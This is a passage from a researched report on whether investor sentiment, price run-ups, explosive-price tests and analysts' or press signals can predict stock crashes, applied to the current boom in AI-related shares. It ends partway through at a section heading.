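Investors' expectations depended mainly on recent returns. A 20% rise in shares over the previous year raised the return that respondents to Gallup's investor survey expected over the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. Across the surveys, returns from a year earlier affected expectations only about a tenth as much as returns from the latest quarter. Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that the return Gallup's respondents expected was highest in January 2000, at 14.3%, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%. The American market peaked in March 2000 and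 hit bottom in March 2009.

If investors forecast well, each extra percentage point of expected return would go with one extra point of actual return, so b would be 1. For Gallup's respondents, b was −1.99 over the next twelve months and −7.49 over the next three years. The twelve-month estimate could easily be chance, because its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −1.37, and researchers usually look for an absolute value of about 2. The three-year estimate had a t-statistic of −4.86, which meets that standard.

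Part of this predictive power comes from share prices. When Greenwood and Shleifer added the ratio of dividends to share prices to the regression, the twelve-month figure for Gallup shrank from −1.99 to about −0.6, while the three-year figure only went from −7.49 to −6.2. The surveys therefore added little to the ratio's predictions over one year, but seemed to add something over three.

Errors in survey forecasts of stock returns may be more predictable than the returns themselves. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a machine-learning model built by Francesco Bianchi, Sydney Ludvigson and two colleagues. They trained it on data from 1970 to 2005, then had it forecast through 2023 using only information available to investors at each date. Its inputs included thousands of economic series and the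 tone of about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its forecasts of one-year returns were 26% to 35% more accurate than those of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. These percentages measure the improvement over surveys, which are a weak benchmark, so they are not comparable with an R² measured against the historical average.

The model's advantage was greatest in turbulent periods, including the falls of 2008 and 2022. Before earnings collapsed in the financial crisis, its forecasts responded to credit risk, government bond markets and surprises in central-bank policy, while survey respondents mostly projected recent trends forward. Respondents rarely predicted that shares would do worse than Treasury bills, let alone lose money, so the survey gave little direct warning of losses, though unusual optimism in it may still be a bad sign.

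### How the indexes did on new data

Baker and Wurgler chose weights that capture what their six series have in common, whether or not that helps predict returns. *Investor sentiment aligned* (2015), by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, weights the same series by how strongly each was related to later returns. Alpha Architect's *Predicting Stock Returns with Investor Sentiment* (2013), a summary of the working paper, reports that the new index's R² was more than five times the original's in sample and more than ten times out of sample.

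The improvement looked weaker when other researchers tested it. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) examined 29 predictors of market returns from recent papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third no longer worked even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. An earlier version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists each predictor's results. The index of Huang and colleagues was still significant in-sample, but its out-of-sample R² was −1.24%. For the share of equity in companies' new financing, an ingredient of the Baker and Wurgler index, the figure was −15.68% in one annual test and −0.32% in another.

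The ratio of companies' investment to their existing capital is one of the better predictors, though it isn't a sentiment measure. When American companies as a whole invested heavily, share returns over the next quarter tended to be lower, and the ratio predicted those returns with an out-of-sample R² of 2.26%. This result concerns the whole economy, so it doesn't show that heavy spending in one industry predicts a fall in that industry's shares.

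The broadest recent comparison is Christopher Kazemi's *Sentiment-Induced Misvaluation and Predictability in Financial Markets* (2025), presented at the American Finance Association's 2026 meeting. Kazemi tested 14 measures: eight surveys, three published indexes and three indexes of his own. He argued that a real sentiment measure should rise while prices are being pushed up and then precede low returns, and that it should work for gloom as well as enthusiasm.

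The surveys often moved with the market but predicted little, while the published indexes predicted returns in some periods but rarely moved with the market. Few measures did both. Kazemi suspects that the published indexes lag behind investors' mood. In his data, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaked in August 2000, but the Baker and Wurgler index kept rising until March 2001. This may be partly because two of its components enter with a twelve-month delay.

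The table gives some of Kazemi's out-of-sample results for 1980 to 2022, by how far ahead the forecast looks:

| Measure | 1 month | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Association of Individual Investors survey | −0.73% | 2.90% | 3.87% |
| University of Michigan consumer survey | −0.45% | −1.54% | 3.35% |
| Baker and Wurgler index | 0.88% | 8.26% | −5.78% |
| Huang and colleagues' index | 1.60% | 10.92% | 3.23% |
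| Kazemi's index combining market data and consumer confidence | 0.13% | 16.36% | 27.08% |

At one month, no measure scores much above 1%, and both surveys predict returns less accurately than the historical average does. Longer-term forecasts look far better, but their scores depend heavily on the period studied. When Kazemi started the data in 1998 instead of 1980, the Baker and Wurgler index's 36-month score rose from −5.78% to 27.68%.

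Huang and colleagues' index scores 1.60% at one month in Kazemi's test, but −1.24% in Goyal and colleagues' test. Kazemi used the first 20 years to fit the regression, so his forecasts begin in 2000, just as the dot-com bubble ended. Any index that was high that year gets credit for predicting the fall that followed.

The predictive power of the tone of company reports showed a similar decline. In *Manager sentiment and stock returns*, Jiang, Lee and colleagues built an index from the wording of financial disclosures. They reported that low returns followed managers' optimism, with a monthly out-of-sample R² of 8.38%. In Kazemi's test, the same index had an R² of 1.77% at one month and predicted returns less accurately than the historical average at horizons of 24 months or more.

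### Why the results weaken

The main difficulty with long forecasts is the small number of independent cases. The three-year return starting in January shares 35 of its 36 months with the one starting in February. Greenwood and Shleifer's three-year result for Gallup rests on 124 monthly observations, but the survey covers only about 15 years, or five separate three-year periods. Two of those periods included the crashes of 2000 and 2008. Standard corrections for overlap widen the margin of uncertainty but don't add independent cases.

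Kazemi's most striking result is an out-of-sample R² of 69% for five-year returns, using an index of tone in news and social media. This result has the same weakness, because the 171 forecasts behind it span fewer than three separate five-year periods.

Researchers can also accidentally use data from after the forecast date. Collecting 60 completed five-year returns before making a first forecast takes ten years. In Kazemi's sample, that wait would leave about 125 forecasts instead of 171, which suggests that some of his regressions used returns investors could not yet have seen.

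The way an index is built can cause the same problem. Baker and Wurgler calculated their weights, averages and standard deviations from all 40 years of data. An investor in 1975 couldn't have known that sentiment was "one standard deviation above average" on a scale that included 1999. If the weights depend on later returns, as they do in the index of Huang and colleagues, a researcher has to recalculate the whole index at each date using only the data available by then. Otherwise, the early readings will contain information about later returns. Kazemi shortened the delays and dropped two ingredients from the Baker and Wurgler index after seeing how it had behaved in the dot-com years, so those years can't be a fair test of his version.

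Slow-moving sentiment measures create a subtler bias. If share prices moved at random and sentiment only followed their level, sentiment would peak at the highest price in any finite record, and every later price in that record would be lower. A regression on the record would tend to find that high sentiment precedes low returns, even though sentiment predicts nothing. Greenwood and Shleifer corrected for this bias and found that it barely mattered, because investors' expectations change quickly. The Baker and Wurgler index moves much more slowly, changing by no more than 0.17 of a standard deviation in 80% of months.

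Even the direction of the effect may differ between markets. Han and Li (2015), in *Can Investor Sentiment Be a Momentum Time-Series Predictor?*, found that high sentiment in China preceded higher returns the next month.

### What this allows for AI shares

The best-supported finding, that sentiment matters most for shares that are hard to value, applies unevenly to AI. CoreWeave is young and heavily indebted, and its data centres' earnings in ten years are uncertain, so it resembles the companies that Baker and Wurgler found most sensitive to sentiment. The main hyperscalers are large and profitable, more like the Nifty Fifty. If investors become less willing to take risks, they may even move money from companies like CoreWeave to the hyperscalers. A slump in sentiment could then hurt AI start-ups and specialist data-centre companies while leaving the biggest spenders almost unaffected.

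The market-wide indexes don't measure feelings about AI, and the measures that do have a short record. As a rule of thumb, a monthly predictor reaches a t-statistic of 2 when

number of months × R² ≈ 4

A sentiment measure that truly explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns (an R² of 1%) would need about 400 months of data, or 33 years, to stand out from chance. An AI sentiment measure that starts with the release of ChatGPT has about 48 months, so it would have to explain about 8%. Jiang and colleagues reported roughly that much for managers' tone, but Kazemi's test reduced it to less than 2%. AI shares may be more predictable than the whole market because so many are hard to value, but even a measure that explained 4% would need more than eight years of data.

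For now, an analyst has to rely on the general pattern. If enthusiasm for AI is unusually high, it is reasonable to expect somewhat lower average returns over the next one to three years, especially on the most speculative shares. An analyst can't use this pattern to predict the date or the odds of a 40% fall. Studies of past price run-ups address those odds more directly.

Survey answers follow recent returns, so pessimism after AI shares have dropped is not evidence that they will drop further. If anything, the American surveys suggest that shares may rise, since respondents were gloomiest in February 2009, shortly before the market recovered.

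## How often a steep price rise ends in a crash

Greenwood and colleagues found 40 run-ups in American industries between 1928 and 2012, where a run-up means that shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell 40% or more within the next two years. That is a crash rate of 53%, nearly four times the 14% base rate.

Even within one industry, some run-ups ended in a crash and others didn't. Software shares met the definition in August 1978 and gained another 128% over the next two years. They met it again in October 1992 and gained 42%. They met it a third time in March 1999, rose 59% in eleven months, and then fell 60%. Aircraft makers had four run-ups between 1939 and 1976, and none ended in a crash.

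Because some industries crashed and others kept rising, the average return after a run-up was unremarkable. Shares rose 7% in the first year and were back where they started after two. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years, and the other 19 gained 46%, which almost exactly cancels out:

(21 × −42 + 19 × 46) ÷ 40 = −0.2%

Greenwood and colleagues therefore accept Fama's claim that a steep rise doesn't, on average, predict unusually low returns. The whole market also returned 0% over the same two years, so the booming industries did no worse than other shares. Cash beat both by about 10 percentage points, whereas industries normally beat cash by about 21 points over two years. With only 40 cases, the 10-point shortfall against cash could be due to chance.

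Selling as soon as a run-up met the definition was often costly, even when a crash followed. In the 21 crashes, prices peaked six months later on average, and by then they were 30% higher. Nine of the crashes began within three months, and those industries had lost 41% on average after a year. In the other twelve, shares were 22% higher on average after a year. The falls were usually abrupt, and 17 of the 21 included a month with a loss of 20% or more.

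The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. The table gives Greenwood and colleagues' results for the United States and, from 1987 to 2012, for other countries. A "further boom" means the shares beat cash by another 40% over the next two years.

| Rise within two years, both in total and against the market | US run-ups | Crashed | Further boom | Run-ups elsewhere | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
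| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

Outside the United States, the base rate for crashes was 24%, and a crash was roughly twice as likely after a price doubling. Greenwood and colleagues controlled for earlier volatility, because volatile industries have both more run-ups and more crashes. The link between run-ups and crashes weakened only slightly.

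The 80% in the last row is 12 cases out of 15. If the cases were unrelated, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 93%. For the 21 crashes out of 40, the range would be about 37% to 67%. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases are related. The 21 crashes fall into about eight clusters by date, and nine of the crashes belong to the booms of the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

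The two-year window also affects the count. Real estate and personal services met the definition in May 1968 and count as crashes. Construction, entertainment and restaurants met it in 1967, during the same bull market, and count as survivors. American shares hit bottom in May 1970, inside the window for the first group and outside it for the second.

### What set the crashes apart

Greenwood and colleagues next checked whether anything that investors could see during the run-up separated the industries that crashed from those that didn't. They compared eleven features, including these five:

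| Feature when the run-up met the definition | Crashed | Did not crash | t-statistic of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the two-year gain that came in the second year, in percentage points | 123 | 91 | 2.99 |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 | −3 | 2.61 |
| Companies that had issued shares in the past year | 34% | 22% | 2.17 |
| Volatility rank | 51 | 49 | 0.46 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 | −0.67 |

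The ranks run from 0 to 100 and compare an industry's companies with all other listed companies. Turnover is the number of shares traded divided by the number that exist. A company counts as having issued shares if it went public or increased its share count by at least 5%.

The strongest of these signals was the path of the price. The run-ups that crashed and the ones that kept going both gained about 50% in the first year, and their gains differed only in the second. Rising volatility and share issuance also helped distinguish the two groups. Turnover didn't, although many accounts of the dot-com bubble stress frantic trading. Both turnover and sales growth were high in nearly all the run-ups, so neither helped predict which would crash.

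Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features, and after a strict correction for multiple testing, only the price path remained statistically significant in the American data. The price path also separated crashes from survivors in the foreign run-ups. Share issuance did so less clearly, and the level of volatility, which was useless in the United States, was the strongest signal.

In the 2017 version of the study, Greenwood and colleagues treated a run-up as suspect if its volatility was above the average for run-ups that crashed. This rule picked out 20 run-ups, of which 60% crashed, compared with 53% of all 40. The same rule for share issuance picked out 13, of which nine (69%) crashed, but it missed the other 12 crashes. Both rules would probably do worse on new run-ups, because the thresholds came from the same 40 cases.

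### Booms in the whole market since 1792

Records of individual industries contain more cases than records of the whole market, but the market records go back much further. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses a monthly price index of 100 large American companies and defines a bubble as a boom followed by a fall that wipes out the whole gain. That means a fall of a third after a 50% rise, or a fall of half after a doubling.

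They checked every month whether prices had risen by a given amount over the previous one or three years, then counted what had happened five years later:

| Rise | Months that qualified | Another rise of the same size | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in three years | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% in three years | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% in three years | 65 | 7 | 10 |
| 25% in one year | 315 | 161 | 37 |
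| 50% in one year | 43 | 18 | 8 |

At the lower thresholds, further booms clearly outnumbered reversals, and Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that a large market run-up is not a reliable sign of a coming crash. They also warn that precise odds calculated from the small counts are "anecdote, not evidence". Each qualifying month overlaps heavily with the next, so one boom can account for dozens of qualifying months, and the seven further doublings and ten reversals may come from only one or two events. The United States is also an unusually successful market, and a similar count for pre-revolutionary Russia would look very different.

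Greenwood and colleagues link run-ups to crashes, while Goetzmann and colleagues report that booms don't predict them. Much of the difference comes from how they count. Suppose an industry's shares double from 100 to 200, climb to 260, and then fall 40% to 156. Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash, but Goetzmann and colleagues wouldn't count it as a bubble because the shares are still well above 100.

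Goetzmann and colleagues compare the number of further booms with the number of reversals, while Greenwood and colleagues compare how often crashes follow a run-up with how often they happen at ordinary times. Share prices usually rise over five years, and a market needs to grow only 8.4% a year to gain 50% in that time. The count of 144 further booms against 50 reversals therefore partly reflects this usual rise, and doesn't show whether a reversal is more likely after a boom than at other times.

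When Goetzmann and colleagues turned to industries, they used nearly the same definition of a run-up as Greenwood and colleagues and got closely matching results. They found 52 run-ups in records from 1871 to 1938 and 48 in records from 1926 to 2024. The years before 1926 provide a true out-of-sample test. In both sets of records, prices were roughly flat on average after a run-up. Like Greenwood and colleagues, they found that crashes were more frequent after booms than at other times.

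Studies disagree about whether a boom makes further large gains more likely. Goetzmann and colleagues looked at industries that had doubled in value within one year and found that the next year brought more large gains as well as more large losses, compared with the market. On this view, a boom mainly shows that an industry has become volatile. Greenwood and colleagues found that further booms were no more likely after larger run-ups. The difference may come partly from measuring returns relative to the market. When Goetzmann and colleagues looked at returns since 1926 without subtracting the market's, outcomes after a boom were worse on average as well as more spread out. The whole market tended to do badly after industry booms, so an investor who moved from a booming industry into other shares would have avoided little of the loss.

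### Investment by the booming companies

A run-up may be more likely to end in a crash if it leads companies to build too much. Arif and Sul (2024) tested this in *Does accounting information identify bubbles for Fama?*, using 240 run-ups in 49 countries from 1992 to 2020. Of these, 114 (47.5%) ended in a crash. The study used the definitions of Greenwood and colleagues.

Arif and Sul's signal is growth in net operating assets, which are the assets a company uses to run its business, such as factories, equipment, unsold goods and unpaid customer invoices, minus operating debts such as unpaid supplier bills. Cash and borrowing don't count. If a company's net operating assets grow from $40 billion to $70 billion in a year, and its total assets average $120 billion, the measure is 30 ÷ 120 = 25%. Arif and Sul ranked each company against all others and averaged the ranks within each industry,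 giving large companies more weight.

An industry one standard deviation higher on this measure was 12.4 percentage points more likely to crash. The figure fell to 8.3 points when Arif and Sul controlled for past returns and the features that Greenwood and colleagues had studied, so the measure helps predict crashes beyond those factors. After a run-up, industries in the top tenth for growth in operating assets lost 3.8% on average over the next two years, while those in the bottom tenth gained 16%. The top group didn't fall sharply until about seven months after its price rise met the definition of a run-up.

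They also fitted their forecast to the run-ups from 1992 to 2011 and tested it on those from 2012 to 2020. Given one run-up that crashed and one that didn't, the forecast would rate the one that crashed as riskier about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one of the better out-of-sample results for any crash signal, though the test covers only nine years.

Operating assets grew faster when investor sentiment was high, and companies that had invested heavily later missed analysts' profit forecasts by more. Arif and Sul read this as evidence that enthusiasm leads managers to overinvest. Growth in operating assets may therefore capture some of what hype measures are meant to detect, using audited accounts instead of opinions.

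Arif and Sul's approach is awkward to apply to AI because they measured investment and share prices in the same industry. In the AI boom, the hyperscalers pay for most of the data centres, while some of the steepest share price rises have been among the chip makers that supply them. Chip makers could therefore invest only modestly in their own operating assets even if their customers were overbuilding.

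### Tests for explosive prices

The signals so far depend on knowing how past run-ups ended. Another group of tests looks only at the shape of a single price series. The best known is the GSADF test (the letters stand for generalised supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller), which Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015. In simplified form, it fits this equation:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here x is the price, μ is a constant and e is chance. If δ is 1, the price wanders at random, moving up or down from wherever it was last. If δ is above 1, the price feeds on itself. With a monthly δ of 1.02, a price of 100 tends to rise by 2 and a price of 200 by 4. The test goes as follows:

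1. Take the data up to some date and estimate δ over every possible stretch that ends there, from a set minimum length upwards.
2. For each stretch, divide δ − 1 by its standard error, and keep the highest result.
3. Repeat for every end date. The highest result of all is the GSADF statistic.
4. Simulate many random series with δ = 1 and see how high the statistic gets by luck. If the real one is higher than, say, 95% of those, the price counts as explosive.

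Using many stretches matters because a boom and its crash can cancel out within one long stretch and leave an estimate of δ below 1.

The test is based on the idea that a bubble component has to keep growing at the return investors demand, so a price that contains one should eventually become explosive. But an explosive price doesn't always contain a bubble, since the price of a company with explosive profits should grow explosively too. Wang and Chen point out that Nvidia's revenue reached $81.6 billion in a single quarter in 2026. They suggest testing the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value, but that again requires estimating fundamental value, which is difficult.

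Tests of this kind have produced conflicting answers about AI. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) studied the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). They found speculative bubbles in the Nasdaq and all of the seven except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. They also found bubbles in the Nasdaq and all seven between 2017 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

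Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance*, argue that standard tests class too many shares as explosive because they assume steady volatility, while AI shares go through long periods of low and high volatility. An older version of the test classed eleven of twelve large technology and chip companies as explosive for 2022 to 2026. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, identified six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. It found no explosive behaviour in the Nasdaq index for 2020 to 2026.

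Even those six are uncertain. Sarkar and Wells used a lenient threshold that about one random series in ten would exceed. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ lay entirely above 1. For most of the other companies, the data were also consistent with a random walk.

These tests also don't date crashes. Sarkar and Wells put the end of Nvidia's explosive period at September 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November. The "end" only means that the self-feeding growth has stopped. Their test dates the start of the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq to April 1995, five years before the peak. The index was then a little over 800, and it was still above 1,100 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002. Someone who sold at the first signal and stayed out would have missed the boom and sold for less than the lowest price of the crash.

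### The log-periodic power law

The log-periodic power law, which Didier Sornette and colleagues developed by analogy with physical systems close to a breaking point, does try to forecast a date. With τ (tau) standing for the time left until the bubble should end, the formula that Cao and colleagues use becomes:

ln p = A + Bτ^m + Cτ^m cos(ω ln τ + φ)

Here p is the price, and A is the logarithm of the price when τ reaches zero. The second term makes the price accelerate as τ approaches zero. With m = 0.5, B = −0.2 and time in months, the price would rise from 45 at sixteen months before the end to 55 at nine months, 67 at four months, 82 at one month, and 100 at the end. The price gains about 22% in each step, but the steps take seven, five, three and one months.

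The last term adds waves around this path, as optimism and doubt alternate. C sets the size of the waves, φ sets their starting position, and ω sets how quickly they bunch together. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before, so crests might come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the end. An analyst fits the formula to a price series and takes the best-fitting end date as the forecast.

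The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and one price series contains few waves, so many combinations can fit almost equally well while giving quite different end dates. Prices can also accelerate because of a run of increasingly good news rather than enthusiasm. Cao and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind often explain bubbles afterwards but give little usable warning.

A trading rule based on their bubble score, which combines this formula with the Hype Index and news tone, earned 34% a year on American shares in a simulation for 2018 to 2024. A rule can earn a high return in a rising market without predicting any crash, so this result is weak evidence of how many crash warnings would have been right.

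For AI, Wang and Chen recommend using the formula alongside explosive-price tests and data on revenue and investment. As of May 2026, they concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the clearest warning signs in private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Private companies have no daily share price, so neither the formula nor the explosive-price tests can cover some of the areas where Wang and Chen think a bubble is most likely.

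### Adding a hype signal to the odds

Suppose an industry has just had a run-up and a hype measure is also unusually high. The record of past run-ups gives a starting point, and the extra signal changes it according to a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (how often the signal appears before crashes ÷ how often it appears otherwise)

After an American run-up, the odds of a crash are 21 to 19. If high hype is 1.5 times as common before crashes as before run-ups that continue, then observing it raises the odds to 31.5 to 19, and the chance of a crash from 53% to about 62%. In the data of Greenwood and colleagues, the same ratio is about 1.4 for the volatility rule and about 2 for the share-issuance rule, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess for a moderately useful signal.

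The same signal raises the probability much less when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of periods end in an investment bust, and the signal appears before 60% of busts and in 40% of other periods. In 1,000 periods, it would appear before 30 of the 50 busts and raise 380 false alarms, so the chance of a bust after the signal would be about 7%. To bring that chance to 50%, the signal would have to be 19 times as common before busts as at other times, rather than 1.5 times.

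Volatility, issuance and hype tend to rise together, so their effects on the odds of a crash can't simply be multiplied. Doing so would multiply the odds by about 1.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.2 and bring the chance of a crash after a run-up to 82%, but that would be right only if the three were independent among run-ups with the same outcome. Hype also tends to follow prices, so much of it is already part of the run-up. The factor of 1.5 for hype has to come from comparing run-ups with one another, and the AI hype measures described earlier cover too few run-ups for anyone to estimate it.

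The plausible range for the crash rate after a doubling in price was about 37% to 67%. Adding the hype signal changes that range to roughly 47% to 75%. The signal raises the estimate by about nine points, but the range is still nearly thirty points wide, so the starting figure matters more than the signal.

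## What analysts, short sellers and the press signalled before the dot-com crash

The dot-com boom is a good place to look for signals that could improve estimates of the odds of a crash, because analysts, short sellers and journalists left dated records of their views while prices were rising.

On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. He made no forecast, but investors took it as a warning, and share prices dipped around the world. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, stood at about 1,300 at the time. It peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000, 39 months after the speech, then fell 78% to a low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002. It didn't regain its peak until 2015.

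Greenspan's warning was a false alarm by the two-year window that Greenwood and colleagues used for industries, because the Nasdaq was more than 50% higher in December 1998. Later doubters spoke up closer to the peak. Owen Lamont's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* collects *New York Times* articles from the period, including an interview with the Nobel-winning economist Franco Modigliani, who had begun selling his shares about a year before the peak. The table shows what would have happened to someone who sold a Nasdaq fund at three of these moments.

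| Moment | Nasdaq | Time to the peak | Rise still to come | 2002 low compared with sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan's speech, December 1996 | 1,300 | 39 months | 288% | 14% lower |
| Modigliani starts selling, about March 1999 | 2,460 | 12 months | 105% | 55% lower |
| Article calling Asian internet shares a bubble, 2 March 2000 | 4,750 | 8 days | 6% | 77% lower |

Modigliani's interview appeared on 31 March 2000, three weeks after the peak, so readers couldn't have copied him in time. The article of 2 March appeared about a week before the peak, but readers couldn't have known it was better timed than earlier ones. The same newspaper had reported in February 1999 that "bubble talk" was back, and the Nasdaq then doubled.

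### Analysts' forecasts

Warnings about the whole market don't show what people thought of particular companies. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, who also worked on *Bubbles for Fama*, studied this in *Bubble Beliefs* (October 2025), which they later retitled *Optimism Everywhere*. They looked at "boom-bust" stocks, which Joachim Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, defines by four conditions:

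- The share price has at least doubled over the last twelve months and also over the last six.
- It has risen in the current month.
- It is more than five times the company's yearly sales per share, or more than five times its book value (assets minus debts) per share.
- It then falls by at least 50% within 24 months.

*Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026) reports 5,306 such episodes in American shares between 1980 and 2023. When these shares peaked, analysts expected an average return of 52% over the next year and a loss on only about 7% of them. They also forecast long-term earnings growth of more than 30% a year, about twice the rate for the average company. Analysts disagreed more about these companies than about others, but mostly over how well the shares would do.

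Analysts expected the average share to return 35%, several times what shares usually earn in a year. High forecasts were therefore normal, and only the gap of 17 percentage points distinguished the shares that later crashed.

Some of the optimism that analysts published during the dot-com years was salesmanship, which could still have encouraged investors but didn't reveal what the analysts thought. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts disparaged companies whose shares they publicly recommended. The following year, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their banking business had influenced their research. Powell, in *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, argues that analysts believe their forecasts, project recent gains forward, and risk less career damage by being wrong along with everyone else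 than by being wrong alone, but that can't fully explain the dot-com years.

Optimistic forecasts also precede poor returns in samples that weren't selected for containing a crash. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, sorted American shares by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. The shares with the most optimistic forecasts later returned substantially less than those with the most pessimistic ones. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to real information. Suppose 2% of ordinary companies become giants, compared with 8% of companies that have grown fast for several years. Fast growth is then good news, but an analyst who pictures the famous winners may put the chance at 20%. Investors who accept that estimate will be disappointed by the share price, even though the company really was better than average.

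*Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, by Thesmar and Verner, assembles the return forecasts that one independent research firm made from 1956 to 2024. The firm lowered its forecasts after prices had risen, and its forecasts helped predict returns. An analyst looking for a warning signal would probably do better with a few forecasters like this one than with an average of all forecasters.

### The press, Yahoo and GameStop

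Journalists wrote more about boom-bust stocks as prices rose, but fewer than 10% of the articles used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". The proportion didn't increase after the shares began to crash.

Stolborg and Greenwood use Yahoo, an early web portal, as their typical case. Its shares peaked in January 2000 and lost more than 90% of their value by September 2001. Press coverage of Yahoo roughly doubled in the three months before the peak. Powell and Klement draw different lessons from Stolborg and Greenwood's findings about this coverage. Powell sees little sign that journalists recognised a bubble. Klement notes that bubble coverage picked up about a year before the peak, had fallen by the time of the crash to about half its 1997 and 1998 share, and became common again only in 2003. On Klement's reading, some journalists did warn about Yahoo but stopped before the warning came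 true. Treating a decline in bubble coverage as a warning would have worked for Yahoo, but one case is not enough to justify the rule.

Shares in GameStop, an American chain of video game shops, rose from about $20 in mid-January 2021 to nearly $350 on 27 January, and were down to about $40 three weeks later. *Squeezing Shorts Through Social Media Platforms* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2023) found that small investors who coordinated on social media had driven up the prices of GameStop and several other heavily shorted shares. Short sellers had sold more GameStop shares than were available for trading, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. As the price rose, many short sellers had to buy shares back, which pushed it higher. Journalists used words such as "bubble" and "mania" at the time.

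GameStop was probably easier to recognise as a bubble because its business had barely changed while its share price rose more than fifteenfold. Yahoo's high share price was easier to defend because the company had fast-growing revenue and a new technology. AI companies are more like Yahoo in this respect, although the press has discussed an AI bubble about as openly as it discussed GameStop. Klement, who makes the comparison, doesn't claim to know which path AI shares will follow.

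A larger study of the dot-com press, *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* by Utpal Bhattacharya, Neal Galpin and colleagues, tested whether coverage helped cause the boom. It classified 171,488 news items about 458 internet companies that had gone public and 458 similar companies outside the sector. Coverage of the internet companies was more positive than coverage of the others while prices were rising, and more negative once they fell. But news explained only 2.9% of the very large difference in returns between the two groups up to March 2000, so press tone mostly followed prices.

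### Short sellers and hedge funds

Short interest in the boom-bust stocks rose only after prices had started to fall. In the last months before the peak, it was about 5% of all shares, which was below the market average.

Short interest can be low even when many people are sceptical, if few shares are available to borrow. Fees for borrowing internet shares were high throughout the run-up and jumped near the peak, which suggests that people wanted to borrow more shares than owners would lend. Suppose a new internet company has 100 million shares, and its founders and early backers hold 80 million that they have promised not to sell for six months. If the owners of the other 20 million will lend only a quarter of them, short sellers run out of shares to borrow at about 5% of the total, however many people think the price is too high.

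Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson's results in *Dotcom Mania*, which covers internet shares from January 1998 to November 2000, suggest that short selling of these shares had reached its maximum possible level. They link the fall in prices to the end of lock-up agreements, under which insiders had promised not to sell, because this brought many new sellers into the market. Companies publish the dates when lock-ups end, so this is one of the few warning signs that comes with a date. It would matter most in a boom with many recent listings, and the evidence comes from only one such boom.

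Hedge funds are private investment funds that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones, so they had even more freedom to act on their doubts. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) used the shareholdings that large American investors report every quarter. The funds' exposure to highly priced technology shares was greatest in September 1999, about six months before the Nasdaq peaked, when these shares made up 31% of their holdings, compared with 21% of the market. One of Powell's articles states that most hedge funds failed to get out in time, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the funds tended to sell individual shares before they fell, and so avoided much of the crash.

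Hedge funds' holdings therefore look like a good warning signal, but outsiders could hardly have used it. Investors have 45 days after a quarter ends to file their holdings. The first filings that could show a drop from the September level covered December 1999 and were due by mid-February 2000, less than four weeks before the peak. A single drop could also have been only a pause. The filings also leave out short positions, so a fund that seemed to be betting on technology might have hedged part of the bet.

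Two funds show why professionals who doubted the boom kept buying. Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, called the boom a Ponzi pyramid and stayed out of it. His clients withdrew billions of dollars, and he closed the fund in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bought technology shares and still held many of them when they fell. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said when he resigned that April.

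### Why a sample of crashes can mislead

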